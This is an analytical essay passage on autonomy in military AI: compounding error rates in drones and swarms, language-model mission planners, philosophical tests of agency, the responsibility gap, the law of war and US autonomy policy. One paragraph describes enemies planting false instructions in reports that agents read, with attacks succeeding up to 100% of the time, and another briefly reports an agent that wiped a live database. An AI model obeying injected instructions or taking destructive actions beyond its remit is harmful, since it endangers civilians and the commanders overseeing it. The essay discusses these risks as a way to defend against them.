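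Mistakes of this kind are easier to accept when the swarm is defending against other drones, because a drone sent to the wrong part of the sky is much less likely to hit a lorry driver. Lockheed Martin (2026) reports that its defensive swarm formed a three-dimensional "wall" against hostile drones at a U.S. Army event. A gap in the wall could still be serious for anyone behind it.

### How errors multiply

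A joined system has to get every step right. Suppose it reaches the correct area 95% of the time, recognises its target correctly 90% of the time and steers accurately onto whatever it has recognised 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all three steps go right in

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.81, or 81% of missions.

Something goes wrong in almost one mission in five, although no single step fails more than one time in ten. Failures become more likely as steps are added. If each step works 95% of the time, every step works in 60% of ten-step missions and 36% of 20-step missions.

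Some of these failures only waste a flight. In the worst missions, the drone navigates correctly, mistakes another vehicle for its target, and steers accurately into it. If every recognition error is a false match, this happens in 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.95, or about 9%, of missions. Better steering would slightly increase that percentage, because more of the drones that had picked the wrong vehicle would hit it.

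In practice, errors often share a cause. Fog can spoil both the picture matching that a drone uses to navigate and its recognition of vehicles. An old map can produce a bad route and hide a new school. An error in one step can also cause an error in the next. In Scaleout's system, the drone has one camera, so it estimates a vehicle's distance using the vehicle's size in the picture and the known size of that type. If it mistakes a 9-metre lorry 600 metres away for a 12-metre launcher, it will place the lorry at 800 metres and check whether a spot 200 metres from the real vehicle is inside its permitted area. Scaleout averages many pictures and reports a final error of 1–2 metres in its tests, but averaging does not help if every picture has the same wrong label.

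Shared causes don't necessarily lower the 81% success rate. If the three errors never happened in the same mission, the system would get everything right 80% of the time. If the navigation and steering errors happened only in missions where recognition also failed, it would get everything right 90% of the time, because the errors would affect fewer missions.

Shared causes of failure reduce the value of checks and spare machines. If the same lorry fools two cameras, or both look through the same fog, the second camera may add very little.

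Drones in a swarm can all fail at once if they run the same network. Suppose ten drones each have a 10% chance of choosing a wrong target on a mission. On average they make one mistake per mission, whether or not their errors are independent. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten drones go wrong is one in ten billion. If the drones share a network that fails under the same conditions, all ten may go wrong in one mission out of ten. An army that tested one drone at a time would measure a 10% error rate in both cases.

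### Language models as mission planners

A language model accepts an order written as a sentence, whereas a conventional route planner takes a destination, a map and some weights. Scout AI's software also reads the documentation for each vehicle and writes commands in the format that vehicle uses, so one order can go to a mixed fleet without engineers rewriting the vehicles' software. The model can produce a plan that nobody wrote beforehand, such as using one drone as a lookout while another waits behind a hill.

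The Belfer Center's *AI's New Frontier in War Planning*, an October 2024 essay by two American officers, described what planners hoped to gain from AI agents. The agents would consider more factors than a staff could, help prioritize targets, account for the enemy's likely response and write the orders that follow a decision. The officers also hoped that software would be less prone to groupthink and to pleasing a superior. Some of this is readily achievable. Illia Pashkov, who runs SINT Labs, told Defense One that agents had done weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. Pashkov also described a company whose agent had wiped a live database.

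Open-ended instructions are convenient but easy to misread. "Make sure the launcher can't fire tonight" might mean destroying it, blocking the only road out of the valley or jamming its communications. A good lieutenant would know that the commander does not want the bridge to the village clinic blown up, or would ask. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about bridges and clinics, so it can take the clinic into account better than a formula with no term for towns, but it may not give the clinic the same weight as the commander would.

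A fluent plan can also hide a practical mistake, such as the pairing of an infrared-guided weapon with a cloud-covered target in the Air Force's trials. Someone who knows the weapon can catch one such error on a screen, but a commander approving a plan for a mixed fleet may have to check dozens of pairings, and the software will change some of them after take-off.

Long missions are harder still. Braga and colleagues cite research in which agents built on language models did well on short tasks but became much less reliable on long ones, because they made planning errors, forgot information and compounded earlier mistakes. They recommend testing any military agent on tasks of different lengths instead of relying on a single accuracy figure. They also recommend measuring how often people override the agent and how long an approval takes.

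Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, made a broader argument in July 2025, which Defense One summarises. A language model performs a limited amount of computation for each word or part of a word it produces, so its answers are unreliable on tasks that need more computation than it can perform. This is a good reason not to have the model itself calculate a route or assign 100 drones. It is a weaker objection to a model that passes such problems to a route planner or an assignment program and uses the result. The model can still give that software the wrong problem, such as finding the best route to the wrong valley.

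An enemy may also try to change the plan by planting false instructions in the reports, messages and other agents' output that an agent reads. Braga and colleagues cite tests in which such attacks on multi-agent systems without adequate safeguards succeeded up to 100% of the time. Their design accepts commands only from authenticated sources and keeps outside information from altering the agent's behaviour. Human approval is another safeguard, but it is weaker if someone gives it only once, before take-off, because a false instruction might arrive later.

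According to TechSpot, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official and co-author of the aircraft-recognition experiments, told WIRED that the United States needs such technology to stay competitive, but that it is hard to verify that these models behave reliably and securely. Engineers can simplify part of the problem by putting the firmest limits in a separate, simpler program. The language model could then propose any plan, and the other program would block every strike outside the permitted area or near a listed building. Scout AI says that Fury enforces limits on timing and authority across the fleet. If the model that writes the plan also interprets those limits, one misreading could corrupt both the plan and the check on it. A separate program avoids that, but it can only check whether the blue truck is inside the permitted area, not whether it is the truck the commander meant.

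## Whether these systems are tools or agents

Software like Scout AI's resembles a tool because it carries out its user's choice, but it also resembles an agent because it chooses among actions to reach a goal. The label matters because people are generally responsible for what they do with a tool, but not for what another agent decides to do.

Researchers draw the line in different places. Four tests are worth comparing, because they can give different answers for the same machine.

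### The goal test: who decides what matters most

Probasco and Jang (2025), in *Military AI*, classify systems by how much discretion they have over goals. A tool has a narrow task and a well-specified goal. They call a system a coach if it has more discretion and can shape goals or decide which comes first when they conflict. An ordinary alarm clock is a tool, even though it interferes with its owner's wish to sleep. An alarm clock that recommended finding a job with a later start would be more like a coach.

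Probasco and Jang's main example is an imaginary drone at the My Lai massacre of March 1968, in which American soldiers killed between 175 and 500 Vietnamese, mostly old men, women and children. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed several times to try to stop the killing. A drone in Thompson's place might tell the soldiers that the villagers were unarmed and urge them to hold their fire. It would be more than a tool because it would be weighing the protection of civilians against the unit's goal of destroying the enemy. It would be a coach if the soldiers could ignore it, and what Probasco and Jang would call an "enforcer" if it threatened to shoot them.

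A system can weigh one goal against another and still count as a tool under this test. A route planner weighs distance against danger on every flight, but a person has set how much extra distance a safer route is worth. If the planner could decide that for itself, it would be more like a coach.

### The adaptation test: would it act differently in a different world

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block the water is not an agent under this definition, because it would not change shape if the pipe were wider. A company that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost.

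Their worked example is a mouse on an icy floor with one square to its left and one to its right. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. Because of the ice, the mouse goes the way it chose only 75% of the time and slips the other way in the remaining cases. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time. The two chances swap, and a mouse that had learned about the ice would start choosing left. By making such changes one at a time and watching what else changes, an experimenter can work out which part of a system makes decisions and what it is trying to achieve.

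Whether a system is a tool or an agent depends on where its boundary is drawn. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its designers together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most software trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because the training process adapts but the finished program generally does not. They consider this an insight because simple systems get much of their apparent purpose from the process that made them.

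### The prediction test: which description works better

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people predict some things from physics and others by treating them as rational agents with beliefs and desires. He called the second approach the intentional stance. It is useless for a falling stone, because a wish to reach the ground doesn't explain why the stone follows a curve. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when it is cold" and the goal "keep the room at 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

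Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They compare two explanations of a system's behaviour: a "device" follows a fixed rule from input to output, and an "agent" acts to achieve a goal. If both are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D).

A is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over the possible goals, and D is its probability averaged over the possible rules.

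They tried this on an object moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the balloons, and the possible rules depended only on the object's last move and what was in front of it. The calculation favoured a device by more than 100 million to one when the object ran in circles for 25 steps, and an agent by about 900 to one when it went straight to a balloon. It still favoured an agent when the object took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because no simple rule would have got it there.

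A system can count as an agent even if nothing inside it resembles a plan. Orseau and colleagues point to a network in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, that picks good moves without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network would take a long list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that the method has been tested only in small grid worlds, and that under the intentional stance, whether something is an agent depends on the observer. Kenton and colleagues add that the calculation considers only what a system actually does, so it could mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent. The method also has little evidence to use when a system has very few possible actions, which is a serious limitation for a weapon whose only choice is whether to fire.

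### The foresight test: could the user have known

According to Matthias (2004) in *The responsibility gap*, a person can be blamed only if they know the relevant facts, are free to decide, and have real alternatives. An operating manual helps a machine's user meet these conditions by describing what the machine will do. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle normally is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame because no user expects that.

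By this test, a machine is its user's tool to the extent that the user could foresee the particular outcome. A machine that fails the test is not necessarily an agent. For example, a person who lays a landmine does not know who will step on it, but the mine has no goals.

### Five systems compared

Probasco and Jang describe target recognition and missile defence as tools. The other entries in the table are inferences from applying each test to typical versions of the five systems.

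| System | Goal test | Adaptation test | Prediction test | Foresight test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | Tool: people set the destination and the weights | Agent: given new winds or radar positions, it finds a different route | Agent: "the cheapest path" is much shorter than a list of routes for every map | Tool if someone checks the route before take-off, less so if it changes in flight |
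| Target recommender | Tool if it labels objects, nearer a coach if it suggests what to do about them | Tool: a trained network gives a picture the same score whether a report leads to a second look or a strike | Mostly tool: on new ground, patterns in the picture predict its labels better than the goal of finding launchers | Mostly tool: nobody can foresee the list, but a person can check each entry before acting on it |
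| Ship's automatic defence gun | Tool: it has one narrow task | Tool: it would fire at the same objects even if hits no longer stopped them | Either: "fire at fast incoming objects" and "protect the ship" are about equally simple | Mostly tool: the crew knows what kind of object it will fire at, but not which one or when |
| Area-searching drone | Tool: people set the target class, area and time | Mostly tool: its criteria for a match stay the same whatever a strike achieves, though its steering may adjust | Agent: the goal of hitting a lorry predicts its search and dive well | Fails as a tool: the user can't foresee which vehicle it will hit, or where and when |
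| Language model that plans missions | Agent: a vague order leaves it to weigh the launcher against the village clinic | Agent, though an unreliable one: a new fact in its instructions can change the plan | Agent: the order predicts its plans better than any fixed rule | Mixed: the user can read the first plan but can't foresee later changes |

The language model belongs in the adaptation column because it receives a description of the situation, although its network is usually as fixed after training as the recommender's. Kenton and colleagues observe that it is easy to tell a person in ordinary language that an action now has different consequences, and a commander can tell a language model in the same way. If the commander adds that the bridge leads to a clinic, the model may plan around the bridge, whereas a recommender that receives only pictures cannot take in that fact.

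A*, a route-planning search method from 1968, is a tool by the goal and foresight tests and an agent by the other two. Someone who finds it absurd to call A* an agent probably thinks agency also involves understanding or the ability to answer for a choice.

### Why agency is a poor guide to danger

A route planner that can choose among three directions for each of 20 legs has about 3.5 billion possible routes. A landmine either explodes or doesn't, according to a single rule. The planner would score far higher on the adaptation and prediction tests, but the mine is much more likely to kill someone.

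The gravity of a choice depends on its consequences and on how easily someone can still correct it. A route for a refuelling aircraft may matter little, and a person can reject it before take-off. The hypothetical drone at My Lai would have had wide discretion but no weapon, and its purpose would have been to save lives. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the related point that a system can have some technical autonomy without raising any question of responsibility.

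Agency and danger are partly related. A gun that can only fire at fast incoming objects can go wrong in only a few ways. A language model in charge of several armed drones might destroy a bridge, jam a hospital's radio or attack the wrong valley, and nobody could list all its possible mistakes in advance. But a law that regulated systems by how closely they resemble agents would still regulate a harmless route planner more strictly than an automatic gun.

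### The view that weapons remain instruments

On the traditional view, a machine is a tool and people are responsible for what it does. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes how this works for cars, refrigerators and guns. The operator is responsible for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer may be responsible for one that doesn't. The paper then objects that an autonomous system may have no operator. This objection is stronger for software that runs by itself on the internet than for a weapon, because somebody decides whether to launch a weapon and where to send it.

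Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, defend a strict version of the instrument view. They write that machines never "make decisions" in a sense that matters for philosophy, ethics or law, and only "execute processes". They think agency implies being able to take responsibility for one's choices, and that this is why courts treat children differently from adults.

Much of the dispute is about what "agent" means. Kenton and colleagues use the word for anything that adapts to pursue a goal, whereas Lundgren and Wood reserve it for beings that others can hold to account. A mission-planning model can be an agent by the first definition and a tool by the second. The remaining disagreement is over whether it is fair to hold a user fully responsible when the machine shaped most of the outcome.

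### The view that people and machines share agency

Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, argues that it is not always fair to call these systems tools, because working with a machine changes how a person decides. Military planners often assume that people and machines have fixed strengths, so that each can do what it does best while the person stays in charge. In Bode's account, agency, the capacity to choose and act, arises from the interaction between person and machine and belongs to neither alone. Some arrangements leave more of it with people, and others shift more of it to the machine.

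If software ranks 130 reports and reviewers have time for only 48, humans make each approval, but the software has determined which reports they choose from. An air-defence operator may have only seconds to decide, as Bode notes, so almost any approval will follow the machine's classification.

Bode prefers the term "human agency" to "human control" because debates about control tend to focus on the last step before a strike and neglect earlier ones, such as preparing the data. She recommends that armed forces map how people and machines interact in each task and decide where a shift towards the machine is acceptable. Such a shift might be acceptable in data processing, for example, but not in nominating targets.

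This describes how targeting works more accurately than the picture of a person using a hammer, but it is less useful for deciding whom to punish. Bode acknowledges that international law has to be addressed to human beings, and warns that the person in the loop may become a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a decision they had little influence over. Douer and Meyer's formula can quantify that influence, but not the blame. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites research in which ordinary people distributed responsibility across a network of people and AI, which is evidence of how people judge but does not justify excusing anyone.

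### The view that "agent" hides human choices

If the Ukrainian account of the Zaporizhzhia strike is right, calling the drone an agent draws attention to how it picked a propane tank and away from the people who sent it to a gas station in a city.

Bode's account also supports this worry. She rejects the idea of a machine agency separate from human activity, because designers build value-laden choices into the technology and people label the data it learns from. In the drone's case, someone also wrote the list of objects it would attack. People chose the threshold, the training pictures and the size of the search area too, even if they never met each other.

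Calling a system a "tool" can also hide how much it does, such as how much the Pentagon's Agent Network may rule out before a commander sees any options. It is safest to state who or what decided each part, as in "People chose the gas station and software chose the tank." This is more informative than "tool" or "agent".

### The American objection to "control"

The United States' directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and avoids the word "control". Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, explain that American officials considered "control" misleading and too restrictive, because it could imply that such weapons were mere tools dependent on constant human input. An American delegation told a UN expert group that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve strikes exercises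 "little, if any, judgment", and that people can also exercise judgement through automation.

The first of these points is sound. A person who approves 590 reports in a row has constant input but may contribute nothing, while a planner who restricts a weapon to one empty square kilometre may prevent most mistakes without further input. But the argument holds only if the earlier judgement was good and still fits the situation when the weapon strikes. The directive seems to account for this. Firlej and Taeihagh point out that a weapon unable to complete an engagement as its operator intended should stop or request further input, which is control in the ordinary sense.

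Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) take the objection further in *Meaningful Human Command*, arguing that "control" assumes simple machines and a commander who micromanages them. They propose "command" instead. Western armies already practise mission command, in which a leader states the goal and the limits and trusts subordinates to work out how to achieve that goal. Hepworth and colleagues see machines moving from tools to teammates under this kind of command.

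The comparison with a subordinate suits a mission-planning model better than a gun, but it leaves out that a lieutenant who exceeds an order can explain why and face a court martial. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several principles of mission command. If the machine can't bear its share of the responsibility, the commander has to bear it, which leads back to the view of the machine as an instrument.

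### The responsibility gap

Matthias thought that nobody has enough control over some machines to take responsibility for everything they do. He imagined a Mars vehicle that learns from experience which ground is easy to cross. It judges a stretch of terrain from its camera, drives on and falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that caused the accident, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on things it had learned on Mars. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap".

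Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war. He imagined an aircraft run by advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has made no error, and it has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Sparrow considers this the least that respect for an enemy requires, and thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.
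2. The candidates are the people who designed the machine, the officer who sent it, and the machine itself.
3. The more autonomous the machine is, the less its designers or the officer can justly answer for what it does.
4. It is hard to see how anyone could hold the machine responsible.
5. It is therefore unethical to use such a machine in war.

Sparrow accepted that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem, but he expected the requirement to be temporary because the military pressures that favour robots would also favour letting them choose when to fire.

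### Replies to the argument

A commander can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing how it will turn out. An officer who launches ten drones over the farmland in the earlier example can foresee about four false matches, though not which lorry drivers will die. Similarly, Matthias allows in a note that the manufacturer of lifts that learn could be at fault for selling them without a proper warning, even if nobody could predict which passenger would be stranded. This reply is strong when someone has measured the error rate in similar conditions. It is weaker when the commander received a false assurance, though whoever gave the assurance is then a good candidate for the blame.

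Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". Relatives of the dead would then know whom to hold responsible, and that person might be more careful about approving the weapon. It is less clear whether the person would deserve the blame, because a general who signs for everything a machine might do gains no control over it. An army could also use a willing volunteer to protect everyone else from blame.

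Others reject the idea that such a machine decides anything. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow's argument is flawed and that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. One can put the objection as a dilemma. If the machine makes its own choices for its own reasons, it is not obvious why nobody could blame it. If it doesn't, its behaviour comes from what people built and ordered, and those people are to blame. Sparrow answers that future machines may fall in a grey area, independent enough to excuse their users but not enough like people to deserve punishment. That is possible, but nothing in the table above is clearly in that area.

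Blame is also only part of what can go missing. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) sets out four gaps that the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguished in 2021:

- Nobody may deserve the blame for a harm.
- The people involved may be unable to explain a decision to others.
- The public may get no explanation from its institutions.
- Nobody may be aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm in the first place.

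If someone accepted responsibility in advance for whatever a drone does, that could help settle who is to blame, but it would not explain why the drone chose a particular lorry. People can also withhold an explanation from the public, as with the unpublished American inquiry into the Minab school strike.

### Does the gap depend on agency?

Matthias and Sparrow reach similar conclusions from different starting points. Matthias's argument requires only a machine whose behaviour nobody can predict. He does not claim that the Mars vehicle has intentions, and says that whether artificial intelligence is "real" intelligence does not matter to his argument. Sparrow relies on a stronger sense of autonomy, in which a machine acts for its own ends. He says that "fire and forget" weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons, so his main argument does not apply to most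 of the systems that armies use now.

However, Sparrow also compares autonomous weapons to anti-personnel mines, which he objects to partly because no one takes responsibility for who dies. Mines are not agents by any of the four tests. If the objection applies to them, it depends on how little the user knows about the eventual victim, so it would apply equally to a drone that searches a large area with very simple software.

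For present weapons, then, the gap depends on unpredictability, which makes it easier to close. An officer who doesn't know what a weapon will do in a town has a reason not to use it there, just as a gunner who can't see through fog has a reason not to fire at a village. Ignorance is an excuse only when the person could neither have known the facts nor avoided acting without them. The hardest case is a weapon that goes on learning after launch, because even careful testing beforehand would describe a system that has since changed. Lundgren and Wood think such a weapon almost certainly couldn't go through the testing that armed forces require before use.

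### How the purpose of a definition moves the line

Lundgren and Wood's framework, drafted in November 2026, allows several definitions at once. They think that definitions of weapons should depend on what people need the definitions for, and they use a yellow Labrador as an example. A geneticist needs a definition that gives the dog's species, breed and the genes for its coat, while a hunter needs one that calls it a dog that people use to retrieve hunted birds.

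Lundgren and Wood criticise two common approaches. One, which they call the standard view, depends on whether a weapon can select and engage targets by itself. The American directive and the Red Cross both take this view. Lundgren and Wood find it too broad for most purposes because it includes landmines, missile interceptors and perhaps even combat dogs. It might also exclude a weapon that is temporarily broken, since it can't select anything in that state.

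Taddeo and Blanchard's more demanding 2022 definition requires an autonomous weapon to be "an artificial agent" that can change its own internal states. Lundgren and Wood object that requiring real agency would limit the category to science fiction. They also object to including a mission's purpose in the definition, because an armed drone would then stop being an autonomous weapon whenever it flew a reconnaissance mission.

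British doctrine from 2017 defined autonomous systems as those "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed Britain to say that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Yet its Brimstone missile, when searching an area for vehicles, would probably count as autonomous under the standard view. Britain has since softened its definition. A language model that turns a typed order into a plan arguably comes closer to meeting the old definition than Brimstone does, although the model may only carry out an attack on a target that a person chose.

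Lundgren and Wood instead propose a base definition that people can add terms to. They define autonomous weapon systems as machine-based weapons that, if working properly, "can identify, select, and engage targets without contemporaneous human input". A broader base definition, for autonomous systems in general, covers machines that pursue a goal set by a person. The added terms can specify, among other things, the level of autonomy, which functions are autonomous, and whether the targets are people or objects.

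| Purpose | Definition | Route planner | Target recommender | Ship's gun | Area-searching drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General principles for military autonomy | Autonomous system | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| Basic rules for autonomous weapons | Autonomous weapon system | Excluded | Excluded | Included | Included |
| Limits on attacks against people | The same, with people as targets | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Included if it targets people |
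| A ban on weapons that learn in use | The same, with learning after launch | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Included if it keeps learning |

The machines are the same in every row. A small addition to a definition can also have unexpected effects. In 2026 the UN expert group agreed on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons that covers systems able to engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood point out that this could include weapons that attack only objects, because debris from a destroyed missile can fall on a town.

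The framework is more useful for writing rules than for settling whether a machine is an agent. Lundgren and Wood want definitions that don't prejudge later debates, but they assume that machines never decide anything, which is one of the points in dispute. A government could also pick additions that exclude its own weapons. Lundgren and Wood ask drafters to be open about such political aims, but the framework can't require it.

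## Rules on what may be delegated

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The main legal limits come from the general law on attacks, which binds the people who plan and order an attack whatever equipment they use. National policies add rules for weapons that engage targets by themselves, and governments have spent years in Geneva discussing an international text on such weapons. Software that only chooses routes or recommends targets gets much less attention.

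### The law of attack

The rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Türkiye are not parties to it, but most governments, including the American one, accept its core rules on attacks as binding custom. It gives attackers three main duties:

- Distinction: under Article 48, forces must tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 also prohibits weapons that attackers cannot aim at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires.
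- Proportionality: Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- Precaution: under Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and choose means and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

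Software cannot take over these duties. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the Geneva talks of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), includes the principle that the law of war imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". If an aircraft destroys the timber lorry, its commander cannot avoid responsibility by saying that the software was supposed to check the target.

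None of these articles sets a numerical standard, so no confidence threshold is lawful or unlawful in itself. Which checks are feasible depends on the circumstances. At the strict threshold in the 10,000-vehicle example, 62% of reports were of actual launchers. An officer with five minutes could hardly justify firing on such a report without looking at the picture, while a ship's crew with 50 seconds can check much less.

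False matches are hard to classify under these rules. Proportionality works well for the farmhouse, which is near a real target, but the weapon has mistaken the timber lorry itself for the target. A lawyer could count the 0.4 false matches expected from a search of 4 square kilometres as incidental harm and weigh them against the value of the launcher. Another could argue that a weapon with a high rate of false matches fails the test of distinction, however valuable the launcher is. The first view would allow many more mistakes when the target is important, and the articles do not clearly settle which view is right.

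### Precautions before anyone fires

Article 57 also covers choices made long before the engagement. A route can be part of the method of attack. It determines where a damaged missile may fall, and the direction of approach determines whether a missile that overshoots lands on a farmhouse or in an empty field. The planner does not have to accept any loss of aircraft to avoid a town, but must consider the people living there. If the software can show the population under each route in a second, it is hard to argue that checking it was not feasible.

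If a change of route in flight delays arrival, precautions that were adequate before take-off may no longer be adequate, because the estimate of civilian harm may be out of date. Someone has to check the estimate again, or must already have set a limit on delay that makes another check unnecessary.

The duty to verify targets also applies to recommendations, because staff who put a building on a list are helping to plan an attack, even if another officer approves the attack years later. Under Article 52, attackers who doubt whether a school is in military use must presume that it is not. A commander who bypasses a warning about old intelligence, as officers reportedly did before the strike on the school in Minab, will find it much harder to show that the staff did everything feasible to verify the target.

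Article 57 also applies to ranking targets. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, attackers must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. A ranking formula that leaves out the risk to civilians doesn't help with that choice, and can put the safer target so low on the list that it is overlooked. Better software may also raise the legal standard, because an army that can compare a building with recent satellite pictures in seconds can no longer call that check impractical.

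### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 requires states that develop or acquire a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This clearly covers an autonomous drone. It less clearly covers a program that only draws up a target list, because the program itself applies no force. However, an army can treat its use of the program as a method of warfare and review that use.

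Machine learning makes such reviews difficult. Recognition gets worse in unfamiliar settings, so a reviewer needs test results for each setting where the army plans to use the weapon. A software update can also change how the weapon behaves without changing its hardware. In the example, moving from the strict threshold to the loose one raises false matches from about 50 to 495.

The December draft from Geneva asks states to review modifications that have a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wanted to delete "significant" because it could let too many changes go unreviewed. Reviewing every small correction would be slow, but an army could run a fixed set of tests after each update and hold a full review if the results changed.

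| Decision | Law of attack | Article 36 review | American directive on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Applies if the route affects the danger to civilians | Applies if the planner is part of a weapon | Does not cover unarmed aircraft, but limits where and for how long a weapon may engage |
| Recommendation | Applies through the duty to verify targets | Unclear for separate software | Does not cover separate software |
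| Engagement | Applies in full | Applies to a new weapon | Applies, with extra review for many autonomous weapons |

### What American policy requires

The Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and replaced it in 2023 with the current Directive 3000.09. The current directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires developers to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and to test them in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must finish its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for further input.

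Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The official in charge of research joins them for the first, and the official in charge of acquisition for the second. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need, but not the legal review.

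Some weapons are exempt from senior review. One exemption covers supervised systems that protect a crewed ship or base from sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other objects, so a gun like Phalanx can qualify. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt if they have no mode designed for autonomous use. A Harpy-style munition that searches for radars would need approval.

Critics focus on the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has no formal or agreed definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the setting. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a missile defence crew and a drone team need different rules, but outsiders cannot tell from the phrase whether a particular weapon fails the standard. The public also cannot learn much from past decisions. DefenseScoop's *Senator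 questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the department has said little about how it has applied the directive or to which weapons.

Just Security also argues that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous. This isn't necessarily a loophole, because armies control many dangers by orders. If a crew may use a drone only with an operator's approval, and obeys, a person still makes the decision. But an order is easier to change than a machine. If jamming defeats half the missions, a commander can lift the restriction overnight, before anyone has tested the drone in that mode. The terms of the exemption should prevent this if the autonomous mode was part of the original design, but they offer less protection if a later software update adds it.

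### The order to revise the directive

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. It ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, then review it every year so that the policy keeps up with AI. The memorandum also aims to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and critics fear that the Pentagon will treat testing as one of those barriers.

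Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former Marine, sent the defense secretary six questions a week later. Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and whether enemies might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause an incident that makes the United States lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country. Other questions covered safeguards for civilians in host countries and how often the Pentagon briefs allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new Pentagon office, has staff dedicated to civilian harm.

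The first and last questions covered AI-enabled decision-support systems as well as weapons. Extending the directive to these support systems would address a gap in its present scope. The directive may currently require approval from three senior officials for a drone that attacks one lorry by itself, but it requires none for separate software that recommends 1,000 targets a day.

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. No revised directive appears to be public as of early December, so it is not known whether the Pentagon has finished one or what it has changed.

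### Anthropic's refusal

Four months before the memorandum, the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic, whose model Claude works within the Maven targeting platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed it to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to give up its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

In a public statement on 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough to run them and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He added that the oversight these weapons need did not exist yet, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability.

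Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement. The department objected to a supplier dictating how the military makes operational decisions. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

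On weapons, the two sides' stated aims were fairly close, but they disagreed about whether the limit belonged in a contract or in government policy. The Pentagon had a good argument that elected governments should make military policy, and that an army cannot depend on software whose seller might object during a war. However, "lawful" was a weak limit, because no American law bans fully autonomous weapons and the department can rewrite its own directive, as the June memorandum soon showed.

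Anthropic's restriction also applied only to engaging targets. Claude could continue to support target recommendations in Maven, as long as people chose the targets and approved the strikes.

### Judgement, involvement or control

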